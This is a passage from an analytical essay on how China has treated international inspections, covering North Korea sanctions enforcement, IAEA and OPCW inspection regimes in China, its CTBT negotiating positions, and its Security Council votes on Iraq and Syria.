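The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2094* (2013) made the requested inspections mandatory, but only for suspicious cargo. In 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, the Council went further and required states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea. King's College London's *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (2016) describes this as the most important of the new measures. Within ten years of refusing to search cargo, China had helped draft the requirement. In the United Nations' *Security Council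 Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016), Ukraine's representative thanks the United States and China for drafting and tabling the resolution.

The UN Security Council left each government to decide how to search cargo. Resolution 2270 doesn't specify whether an officer must open a container or may just read its paperwork, and it doesn't provide for anyone to check the work of Chinese customs.

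### Who has to agree at sea

The rules for the high seas remained much weaker. Suppose a naval patrol believes that a freighter registered in Togo is carrying North Korean coal. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* (2017), the patrol would have to proceed as follows:

1. It asks Togo for permission to board.
2. If Togo refuses, Togo must order the freighter to a convenient port, where the local authorities search it.
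3. If Togo does neither, or the crew ignores its orders, the Council's sanctions committee must consider penalties against the ship.
4. If the committee imposes them, Togo must strike the ship off its register.

All 15 Council members sit on the committee, which decides by consensus, so China alone can block the fourth step. The patrol may not board by force at any step. An early American draft would have let navies use force against listed ships, but the United States dropped that provision during negotiations with China and Russia. The Council also specified that these rules apply only to North Korea and do not create customary international law, much as it had said that the Iran deal set no precedent.

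### What the sanctions cost China

China accepted economic costs in 2016 and 2017, when the Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, for which China was the main customer. After the September 2017 vote, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that the bans now covered 90 per cent of North Korea's exports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). Japan expected the textile ban alone to cost Pyongyang $800 million. By contrast, China had made sure that the Council never banned purchases of Iranian oil.

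The UN Security Council did not cut off North Korea's fuel, however. Its *Resolution 2397* (2017) allows the country up to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. The September resolution's ban on joint ventures also exempted existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea.

China carried out at least some of the sanctions it had voted for. It reported to the sanctions committee that it had stopped issuing new work permits to North Koreans on 22 September, 11 days after the Council banned them (United Nations, 2017). It still honoured contracts signed before the ban, as the resolution allowed. Imports from North Korea fell by about 88 per cent in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures, which leave out smuggling. A fall that large must still have hurt some Chinese businesses.

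### The Panel of Experts and the barges

Outsiders learned about smuggling mainly from the Panel of Experts, which the Council created in 2009 to investigate breaches of the sanctions. The Panel, which had up to seven members at first and eight from 2013, analysed shipping records, satellite images and information from governments, but it could not search ships or make governments answer its questions. The UN Panel of Experts (2013) judged that sanctions had not halted North Korea's weapons programmes but had probably delayed them considerably.

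The Panel's later findings were worse for China. In March 2020 it passed on one government's estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tons of coal between January and August 2019, despite a total ban. The same government thought that North Korean ships had transferred 2.8 million tons of this to Chinese barges. In these ship-to-ship transfers, the vessels meet offshore so that the receiving one can reach port with no record of having visited North Korea.

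China usually says it obeys the rules. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says the government has "strictly implemented" the UN Security Council's resolutions. China has also challenged evidence that North Korea violated sanctions. In 2018 and 2019, the United States asked the sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded its yearly limit on refined fuel and to stop further deliveries. China and Russia held up both requests and asked for more information.

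China had some reason to doubt the fuel figures, since the American totals depended on assumptions about how full each tanker was. The coal figure was also only an estimate, and the Panel did not name the government that supplied it. But even if the true amount was half as large, well over a million tons of banned coal would have moved to Chinese barges in eight months. Those barges presumably unloaded in China, where officials can search them without a flag state's permission and are required to do so by resolution 2270. Whether China lacked control over local traders or chose to ignore the trade, it was not fully enforcing a rule it had helped to draft.

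### The veto of May 2022

In resolution 2397 the Council also decided to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022. The United States then proposed cutting the yearly limit on crude from 4 million barrels to 3 million, and the limit on refined products from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. Thirteen members voted for the draft on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed it.

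China argued that more sanctions would hurt ordinary North Koreans and would not restart talks. It also complained that the United States had offered North Korea too little for pausing nuclear and long-range missile tests from 2018. China and Russia had proposed lifting some of the sanctions in 2019. China's argument has some support in the resolutions, because the Security Council promised in 2006 to review its measures in light of North Korea's compliance.

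The Council had demanded much more than a pause in testing, though, and North Korea had not readmitted a single inspector. The veto is also hard to reconcile with China's vote in 2017, when it agreed that another long-range launch should lead to tighter oil limits. China could have bargained over the size of the cut, but it refused any cut at all.

### Russia ends the Panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted to renew it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date. The Panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force.

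China's abstention did not affect the result, but it showed that China would not defend a body it had voted to create and whose reports had repeatedly embarrassed it. In 2003, China had supported reporting North Korea to the Council when Russia would not. This time it abstained while Russia ended the UN's main independent check on the sanctions.

In October 2024, 11 states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the Panel's work. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The Panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, which slowed its work but made its findings harder for Beijing to dismiss as Western accusations. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council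 Information Office "rejects attempts to replace the UN platform" in arms control. It does not mention the monitoring team in that passage, but China could easily apply the same objection to the team.

### What the IAEA can see from outside

The IAEA still reports on North Korea every year, using satellite images, published photographs and other open sources. In 2017 it formed a team to do this and to prepare for inspectors to return.

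Satellites are most useful for watching the small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. It releases steam and warm cooling water when it runs, so analysts can count the days of operation and estimate the plutonium produced. The reactor gives off about 20 megawatts of heat, and each megawatt-day yields very roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium. In 300 days at full power, it would make 20 × 300 × 0.9 = 5,400 grams, or close to one warhead's worth. But images do not show the power level precisely, and running at half power would halve the figure.

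Uranium enrichment is much harder to monitor. A centrifuge hall uses little power for its size and can look like an ordinary factory. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges, which gave analysts an idea of the equipment but not of its output. The IAEA can see a new building go up and count its cooling units, but it cannot determine how far North Korea has enriched the uranium inside or where the finished material goes. To do that, it would need samples and the plant's records, which the Council ordered North Korea to provide in 2006.

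### China stops mentioning denuclearisation

In 2016 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still put the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula first among three commitments in its statement on resolution 2270, followed by stability and dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited North Korea in 2019, Chinese media quoted him as saying that China would play a constructive role in denuclearisation.

Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* points out that China's November 2025 white paper did not repeat its support for that goal, and that Xi did not mention it when he met Kim in September 2025. Xi went to Pyongyang in June 2026, days after Kim unveiled a new plant for making nuclear material. According to ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026), state media in both countries devoted thousands of words to the visit without mentioning the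 weapons. When the two leaders met again in Beijing on 1 December 2026, Xi promised closer economic cooperation but again did not address the nuclear programme.

Four omissions of denuclearisation from public statements in about 15 months look deliberate, though a single one would prove little because leaders often leave out awkward subjects. But China has not formally dropped the goal, and South Korea's foreign ministry insisted in June that Beijing still supports it. After Xi met President Trump in May 2026, the White House said the two had confirmed denuclearisation as a shared aim, but China said only that they had discussed the nuclear issue.

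Jiyong Zheng, a scholar at Tianjin Foreign Studies University, writes that Beijing now puts stability ahead of denuclearisation because it increasingly sees the old order of priorities as impractical. Chen (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*, writing that pressure would probably only sour relations.

In the 2010s, China joined the consensus behind the IAEA General Conference's yearly resolutions calling on North Korea to cooperate with the agency. This support required little of China, because the resolutions carried no penalties.

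### How much would China pay for access?

China was most willing to make sacrifices in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea was testing rapidly and an American attack seemed possible. Haley told the Council in September 2017 that "we will act to stop it ourselves" if the tests continued. At the same meeting, China's ambassador asked Washington not to seek regime change or send troops north, and to remove an American missile defence system from South Korea. China therefore had reasons besides inspections to support sanctions, and its support weakened once the danger of war receded.

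China can fairly argue that sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. The Council never offered to lift a specific sanction in return for a specific inspection, so North Korea had little to gain by opening a single building to inspectors. China also fears a collapse that could send millions of refugees across the border. Russia has probably given North Korea economic and military help in return for weapons and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, which makes Chinese pressure less effective than it was in 2017.

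China has more economic leverage over North Korea than any other government. China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's official foreign trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). It could make some of its new economic help conditional on a first IAEA visit, without voting for new sanctions. Neither government announced any such condition in December.

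Xi's promises may also conflict with existing sanctions. He called for more cross-border infrastructure, but resolution 2397 bans the supply of industrial machinery, vehicles, steel and other metals to North Korea. The Council's sanctions committee can approve joint public infrastructure projects that make no profit, so China could lawfully pursue at least some of this work. China voted for these sanctions and would violate them if it built without asking the committee.

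## What inspections does China accept on its own territory?

Chemical weapons inspectors have visited China about twice a month on average since 1997. Nuclear inspectors may enter only civilian plants that China has put on a list, and China can remove a plant from the list. Nobody can yet demand to search China for a secret nuclear test, because the treaty that would allow it has never entered into force. China has sent the UN yearly declarations on biology since 1988, according to its foreign ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), but no inspectorate for biological weapons exists to check them.

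### A list that China controls

In September 1985 China surprised an IAEA conference by offering some of its civilian nuclear plants for inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* notes that the other four nuclear-weapon states had already done so, and that inspectors had first visited a Soviet plant the month before. China and the IAEA signed a voluntary-offer agreement three years later, and it took effect in September 1989. China did not join the NPT until 1992.

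Under the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China lists the plants eligible for inspection and may add or remove any as it sees fit. The IAEA then chooses which of the listed plants to inspect, and its inspectors use much the same methods there as in Iran.

But in China, the inspectors check only that nobody has removed material from a chosen plant in a way the agreement forbids. The agreement forbids very little, because Article 12 lets China withdraw material by notifying the IAEA, and safeguards on that material then end.

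| | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|
| Material under safeguards | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Material at plants that the IAEA has picked from China's list |
| Taking material out of safeguards | Only in a few defined cases | By notifying the IAEA |
| Undeclared places | Special inspections, and visits under the Additional Protocol while Iran applied it | No right to visit |
| Individual inspectors | Iran may reject them | China may reject them |
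| Ending the agreement | Only by leaving the NPT | Six months' notice, after consultations |

China and Iran both have the right to reject inspectors, one of the few terms they share. Iran has used it to bar experienced inspectors. If China's refusals obstructed inspections, the Director General could take the matter to the Board. If inspectors could not account for material at a chosen plant and China did not correct this, the Board could report China under Article XII.C of the Statute, the procedure it used against Iran. But China could avoid most such disputes by lawfully withdrawing the material first.

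By April 2026 China had offered 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), up from nine in 2004. They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. The IAEA applies safeguards at very few of them. In 2022 it did so at one power reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). Hiroshima for Peace recorded that in 2019 the IAEA had also applied them at a research reactor.

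The IAEA, not China, keeps the number of inspected plants small, because its budget is limited and it learns little by proving that a country with a legal nuclear arsenal has kept one reactor's fuel in civilian use. The agreement also limits the agency's spending to what this modest purpose requires. The United States offers all its civilian plants for inspection, while China offers only those it selects, yet in 2022 the IAEA had only a single storage site under safeguards in the United States.

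The IAEA does not publish inspection counts for nuclear-weapon states, so only the agency and China know how often inspectors visit the Chinese plants. For 2024 the agency concluded only that nuclear material in the selected facilities in these states had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In its statement for 2022, the agency added that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia or Britain, but it did not say the same of China or the United States. This suggests that at least one of them had withdrawn material, perhaps in a routine transfer between plants.

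### An Additional Protocol without the visits

China signed an Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998, and it entered into force on 28 March 2002 (IAEA, 2026). China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force, as Chinese officials often point out. However, its protocol lacks the provision that makes the standard version intrusive.

China's additional protocol does not provide for complementary access, the IAEA's term for inspectors' visits under the protocol. China instead sends the IAEA information, mainly about its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, which helps the agency look for undeclared nuclear work in those countries. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that Russia's protocol also lacks complementary access. The American protocol provides for it, as do the British and French ones to a lesser extent.

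Inspectors used this provision in 2019 and 2020 to visit three undeclared places in Iran, according to the IAEA, and the uranium particles they found led to most of the Board resolutions that China later opposed. The agency would have no right to inspect a warehouse in Sichuan on similar suspicions.

The IAEA would also have less reason to make these visits in China, since the NPT lets China keep undeclared nuclear material for weapons. China can therefore leave the visits out of its own protocol without breaking any promise. Its position is more awkward when it recommends the protocol to others. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supported making both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol universal. Non-nuclear-weapon states can adopt only the version with the visits, so China was encouraging them to accept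 visits that it had left out of its own protocol.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member and subjects all members, including China, to the same inspection rules. Governments must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides which of them to inspect. China cannot exempt a plant from inspection by leaving it off a list if the plant still handles enough of these chemicals.

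In a **routine inspection**, the OPCW's inspectors check that a declared plant is doing what the government said. They usually give two to five days' notice. They tour the production area, compare records with the declaration and look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals, and at some plants they can take samples. China can object to particular inspectors when the OPCW proposes them, and it can protect commercial secrets. Inspectors may also need China's agreement to enter parts of a site unconnected with the declared chemicals.

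China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to its State Council Information Office. The other 193 must include visits to munitions that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Japan has to destroy under OPCW supervision. By July 2025, China's foreign ministry put the total at more than 726. China claims to have received more inspections than any other member. These are China's own figures, but the OPCW carries out every inspection and would know if they were badly wrong.

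Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the best evidence that China can tolerate foreign inspectors. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have entered hundreds of working Chinese factories, where they might learn something useful to a competitor. China could end these inspections only by leaving the convention. It has tried to influence how the system works, and in April 2023 it submitted a position paper calling for industrial verification that was "better structured, more reasonable and more efficient". Because China has so many declared plants, it has an interest in how the OPCW allocates inspections.

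But the 701 routine inspections are weak evidence of how China would respond to an accusation. Under the convention, any member that suspects a violation can request a **challenge inspection**, in which the OPCW searches any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. If the inspection goes ahead, the host can use "managed access", for example by covering equipment, shutting down computers or letting inspectors enter only some rooms of their choice, but it must still help them resolve the suspicion.

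No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Such a request, like one for an IAEA special inspection, would amount to a public accusation, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. China has therefore never had to apply the rule it accepted, which would let foreigners search its military bases at short notice.

China had hoped for milder inspections. Johnson (2009) explains in *Unfinished Business* that the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, probably expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted, American defence and intelligence officials began to worry about what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. In July 1991 Washington proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved of it, while Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening.

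Discoveries in Iraq after the Gulf War persuaded most governments that inspectors needed stronger powers. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled on a compromise from Australia and Britain, which combined short-notice searches with managed access. China had preferred weaker inspections, as had the United States, but it accepted the stricter terms, signing the convention in 1993 and ratifying it in 1997.

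### The *Yinhe*

Six months after China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States accused it of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In July 1993 American officials told Beijing that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on its way to the Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient for mustard gas, and thionyl chloride for both mustard gas and nerve agents, but both chemicals also have civilian uses.

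China investigated and said that the chemicals were not on board, but the United States did not accept this. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and American pressure kept it from docking at ports in the region, so it waited in international waters for about three weeks. China eventually agreed to a search at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi and Chinese team searched the cargo, with American experts advising the Saudis, and reported on 4 September that it had found neither chemical.

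The United States said it had acted in good faith on intelligence that turned out to be wrong, and it refused to apologise. Chinese officials resented both the search and the refusal. The episode gave them an example of what they feared from inspection: a powerful government could make a secret allegation that proved false, and a Chinese company would suffer the losses while the accuser faced no penalty.

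The *Yinhe* case can also support the opposite conclusion. China's denials had not settled the matter, but an intrusive search with American experts present cleared China within days. China lacked an agreed procedure. The chemical convention was not yet in force, so no international body had examined the American evidence before the ship was stopped, and there was no penalty for a baseless accusation. China wanted both protections in the next treaty it negotiated.

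### How to trigger a search for a nuclear test

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, four months after the search at Dammam. China was still testing weapons at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang, and suspended its tests only late in the negotiations. The treaty would set up a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions, and inspectors might need to visit the source of a suspicious signal.

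The United States wanted governments to be able to base an inspection request on any information, including information from "national technical means", the satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources that a government operates itself. China wanted to exclude all information from these sources. According to Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, Chinese negotiators called it "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". China and Pakistan both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, had represented his government at the search of the *Yinhe*.

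China accepted surveillance in principle. It proposed that the treaty have its own internationally funded satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. These would have given every member data that only a few governments could collect. Most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive. China was less enthusiastic about some equipment that could have revealed its own tests. It opposed including sensors for the radioactive gases that leak from underground explosions, and it objected when Russia proposed extra stations near the main test sites. Negotiators eventually moved a station in Kazakhstan closer to Lop Nor, which did not require China's explicit consent.

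Other governments shared many of China's concerns about abuse. Much of the non-aligned group opposed the use of national intelligence, and Russia wanted to rule out intercepted communications and information from spies. Israel, a close American ally, sought slow and restrictive inspections because it feared its neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear centre at Dimona. The *Yinhe* incident may have hardened China's position, but a government with something to protect could take the same position without such an experience.

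Timing mattered because some of the evidence disappears quickly. Xenon-133, a gas that can seep out of an underground explosion, is one of inspectors' best clues, but it has a half-life of about 5.2 days. China proposed up to three days of compulsory consultations, followed by up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. Inspectors might not arrive for 24 days, the same period China later accepted for refused sites in Iran. By then only about 4 per cent of the xenon would remain, compared with about 40 per cent after a week. China's own experts had pointed out that the gas would be undetectable after two weeks. Inspectors could still look for longer-lasting traces, such as radioactive argon or an underground cavity.

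The hardest argument was over who should approve an inspection. Negotiators compared two procedures:

- Under a "red light" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it. The chemical convention works this way.
- Under a "green light" rule, nothing happens until enough members of the council vote in favour.

China insisted that an inspection go ahead only if the treaty's 51-member council voted to approve it. The chairman of the talks proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes. The United States could accept this, but China wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, and said it would not sign otherwise. The two countries negotiated directly and settled on 30 votes. This was the only substantive change to the chairman's final text.

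The four extra votes China won with its threat made it harder for Washington and its allies to outvote it. Ten council seats go to North America and Western Europe and seven to Eastern Europe. If all 17 voted for an inspection, it would need 13 votes from other regions, rather than nine. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. But China has no veto, so 30 other governments could send inspectors to Lop Nor over its objection.

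China got less than it wanted on intelligence. Under the treaty, a government may use information from its own satellites and sensors if it obtained the information in line with "generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase negotiators understood to exclude espionage. China also failed to get the slower timetable it wanted. The treaty encourages consultations but does not require them, and inspectors must arrive within a week of a request.

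Once there, inspectors could work for 60 days, and for up to 70 more if the council agreed. They would have to begin with the less intrusive methods and get separate approval to drill. China could use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to a test. The council could also penalise a government that made a frivolous or abusive request, for instance by charging it for the inspection, a kind of penalty Washington had not faced over the *Yinhe*.

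According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, China held out on two issues towards the end. It was concerned about the possible abuse of inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only once every state capable of testing had joined. China won the second point too, which is one reason none of these inspection rules applies today.

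### Stations without a treaty in force

China signed the test-ban treaty on 24 September 1996, immediately after the United States, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, including China and the United States, which have not. China says that it supports early entry into force and is preparing to carry out the treaty at home, but 30 years have passed since it signed. It may be waiting for the United States to ratify, since ratifying first would bind China without bringing the treaty into force.

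The network of sensors is operating provisionally. China is responsible for 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory that analyses radioactive samples. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in its April 2026 report that all of them exist except an infrasound station in Beijing, which still has no site. Infrasound stations detect the very low-pitched sound of an explosion in the atmosphere.

A station officially joins the network when it meets the technical standards and sends reliable data to the treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. The CTBTO counted five certified facilities in China in November 2023. A sixth, an infrasound station at Kunming, followed in August 2025, so half of the planned 12 are now certified. Two months later, China and the CTBTO began certifying earthquake sensors in Xi'an and Shanghai.

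These stations give the outside world real information about China, but they do not allow foreigners to inspect a suspicious site, such as a tunnel at Lop Nor. Chinese institutions run the stations at agreed locations. If sensors in China or a neighbouring country recorded something that looked like a nuclear test, other governments could ask China about it but could not yet demand an on-site inspection.

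### The 2025 paper on disarmament verification

None of these arrangements covers China's nuclear warheads, and China does not let anyone verify how many it has. It gave its general view on checking such weapons in May 2025, after the UN General Assembly asked governments about creating a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification. The group would study problems such as how an inspector could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one.

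*Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins by endorsing effective verification. In China's view, it makes compliance with disarmament treaties more credible and could be an "important guarantee" for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. Discussing verification can also build trust, including between countries with and without nuclear weapons. China says it has studied verification methods extensively, and it is willing to see the group established.

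However, it attaches several conditions. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the test ban, would have to authorise the group, guide its work and decide whether to renew its mandate. The group, like the conference, should work by consensus, so China or any other member could stop the group from starting, block a conclusion or prevent the renewal of its mandate.

China's most important condition is that the group of experts should not create standard models for verification, even "in disguised form", or settle in advance how future treaties will work. China argues that verification measures "cannot be developed away from the specific treaties" and that there should be no universal template.

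There is a sensible technical case for this. A treaty that limits missiles may require inspectors to count launchers, while one that abolishes warheads would require them to follow each weapon through a dismantling plant. Procedures designed for one would be of little use for the other. China also points out that experts from countries without nuclear weapons must not learn how to design them. A country with a small arsenal may have more to lose from revealing where its weapons are than a country with thousands of them.

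The history of the test ban weakens China's case for waiting, though. In 1976, the Geneva forum set up a group of scientists to study how an international network could detect underground explosions. According to Johnson, governments without nuclear weapons had pressed for this partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a test ban. The scientists worked for almost 18 years before negotiations on the treaty began, and ran three trials of possible networks. Much of the technical work was done by the time diplomats needed a monitoring system, and governments still chose the final rules. China can fairly point out, however, that this group worked within the Geneva forum, as China wants the new group to do.

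No treaty limits the size of China's arsenal. If verification must always belong to a specific treaty, as China requires, inspectors have nothing to verify in China until it joins one, an effect the paper does not mention. China says that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first, and that expecting it to join their negotiations now would be unfair and unrealistic. It can therefore support verification while indefinitely postponing verification of its own weapons.

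China repeated most of these points in its NPT report of April 2026, though it now said that verification "should not", rather than "cannot", be developed without a treaty. It added that nuclear-weapon states should increase transparency voluntarily, according to their own circumstances. The report's example of Chinese openness was a March 2026 visit in which China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing, where construction had stopped at 85 per cent complete.

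China has long called for one proposed treaty that could give inspectors access to more important sites, a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It says the ban should be non-discriminatory and "internationally and effectively verifiable". To check such a ban, inspectors would probably need access to enrichment and reprocessing plants in every nuclear-armed country, including China. But China insists only the Conference on Disarmament may negotiate the treaty, and the conference has not managed to start negotiations.

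## Does China object in principle, or only when it is inspected?

China does not object to intrusive inspection in principle. In 2002 it voted to give inspectors immediate access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, and it has since pressed Australia and Japan to accept more outside checking than either had offered. But it has also voted against much milder demands on North Korea, Syria and Iran. A belief in sovereignty could explain only the votes against, and a simple double standard only the votes in favour.

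### Five explanations and what each predicts

If China objects on grounds of sovereignty, it believes that no government should have to admit inspectors against its will. It would then oppose compulsory inspections of rivals and friends alike. Any Chinese vote to force inspectors on an unwilling state counts against this explanation.

**Self-exemption** would mean that Beijing objects to inspectors only in China. It should then support strict rules abroad and resist similar rules at home. Evidence that China admits inspectors to its own sensitive sites would weaken this explanation, as would evidence that it shields another country when it has nothing to lose from an inspection there.

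The **legality** explanation is that China accepts inspection wherever a treaty obliges a state to allow it. This includes inspection required by binding Security Council decisions, whose authority comes from the UN Charter. If this is right, China should support inspectors who are enforcing an existing duty, whichever state they are inspecting, and object to demands that go beyond that duty. The explanation cannot account for China's votes to create new duties, because those duties do not exist until the vote has passed.

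China may instead treat inspection as a **substitute for force** and support it when the likely alternative is war. If so, its support would rise when an attack looks likely, and fall when the danger passes or when Beijing thinks a government will use the inspectors' findings to justify an attack.

Finally, **alignment** would mean that China's vote follows its relations with the target and with Washington. China would be strict with rivals, lenient with partners, and more willing to join American initiatives when relations with the United States are good. This explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards, because if China votes against a partner, one can always say that Washington mattered more that year. A fair test therefore requires cases where both relationships favor the same vote.

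### Iraq, 1999 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and China voted for the terms. A UN commission called UNSCOM inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear one. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back.

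A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Resolution 1284 required Iraq to give UNMOVIC's teams "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle they wished to inspect. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), 11 members voted in favour on 17 December and none against, while China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

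China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, attacked the conduct of the previous inspectors but did not dispute that Iraq owed the inspectors access. He called UNSCOM "infamous" and accused its former head of misleading the Council. He said UNSCOM had brought chemical agents into Baghdad without permission and had pulled out of Iraq without consulting the Council. He also said it had reported a lack of full cooperation when hundreds of inspections had gone well and only a few had caused minor problems. Qin wanted the Council to have "absolute control" over the new commission.

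Qin also objected to the terms for suspending sanctions. Iraq would have to cooperate fully for 120 days before the Council suspended them, and then only for 120 days at a time. China wanted a good report from the inspectors to trigger the suspension automatically. The Acronym Institute quotes Qin asking why Iraq would cooperate if it could see no "hope at the end of the tunnel". France also abstained, and it too complained that the text was unclear about when sanctions would end.

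Three years later, with the United States preparing for war, China voted for much stricter terms. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reprints resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. Inspectors could enter any building, including the presidential palaces that had previously had special protection. They could:

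- interview people without an Iraqi official present, and help them and their families to leave the country for the purpose;
- halt all traffic on the ground and in the air around a site, so that nobody could remove anything;
- destroy banned weapons on the spot; and
- choose their own teams, with no Iraqi say over individual inspectors.

The inspections of Iraq under Resolution 1441 went further than anything in the 2015 Iran deal. Zhang (2002), China's deputy ambassador, said in *Explanation of Vote on Resolution 1441* that China favoured more effective inspections as long as the rules were "practical and feasible", and he asked for respect for Iraq's sovereignty. But much of his speech concerned what would happen if Iraq refused. He welcomed the removal of "automaticity", meaning any wording that would have authorised force without a further Security Council discussion. China, France and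 Russia put the same reading in writing that day in a statement attached to *Letter dated 8 November 2002* (Zhang, Lévitte and Lavrov, 2002). The American representative read the text differently, saying that nothing in it prevented a country from acting to defend itself against Iraq or to enforce UN resolutions.

In February 2003 China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told the Security Council that the inspections in Iraq were working and that the inspectors needed more time, according to UN News (2003). The United Nations' *Iraq Cooperating with Disarmament Procedures, but Many Banned Weapons Remain Unaccounted For* (2003) lists France, Russia and Germany alongside China as supporters of continued inspection. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Tang urged Iraq to cooperate more fully but opposed a new resolution, "particularly one authorizing the use of force", according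 to UN News.

Iraq offers the best evidence that China has used inspection as a substitute for force. China abstained in the 1999 vote on inspections, when no invasion was in prospect, but wanted inspections to continue in 2003, when they were the main alternative to an invasion. China's relations with Washington can explain part of this change. They were poor in late 1999, months after American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and had improved by 2002. But a wish to please Washington would not explain why China still supported the inspectors in March 2003, after Washington had lost patience with them.

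### Syria, 2011

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The United States said it had been a reactor for making plutonium, but Syria said it had no nuclear purpose. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008. According to the Board's resolution (IAEA 2011), Syria then refused to discuss the site substantively and did not grant repeated requests for information and access to other places.

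Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that on 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the alleged reactor or supply its design before construction. The Board also referred Syria to the Security Council. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* gives the vote as 17 to six, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. China voted against, along with Russia, Pakistan, Azerbaijan, Ecuador and Venezuela.

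AFP's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations* (2011) reports that China and Russia told the IAEA Board they saw no reason to refer Syria to the UN. Russia called the referral "untimely and not objective" and the evidence hypothetical, according to Fox News' *U.N. Nuke Agency Rules Syria Violated Safeguard Agreements*. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, conceded that he lacked "absolute proof" but thought the evidence solid enough to act on. Carnegie Endowment (2011) observed that many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, no longer trusted the agency's staff on verification.

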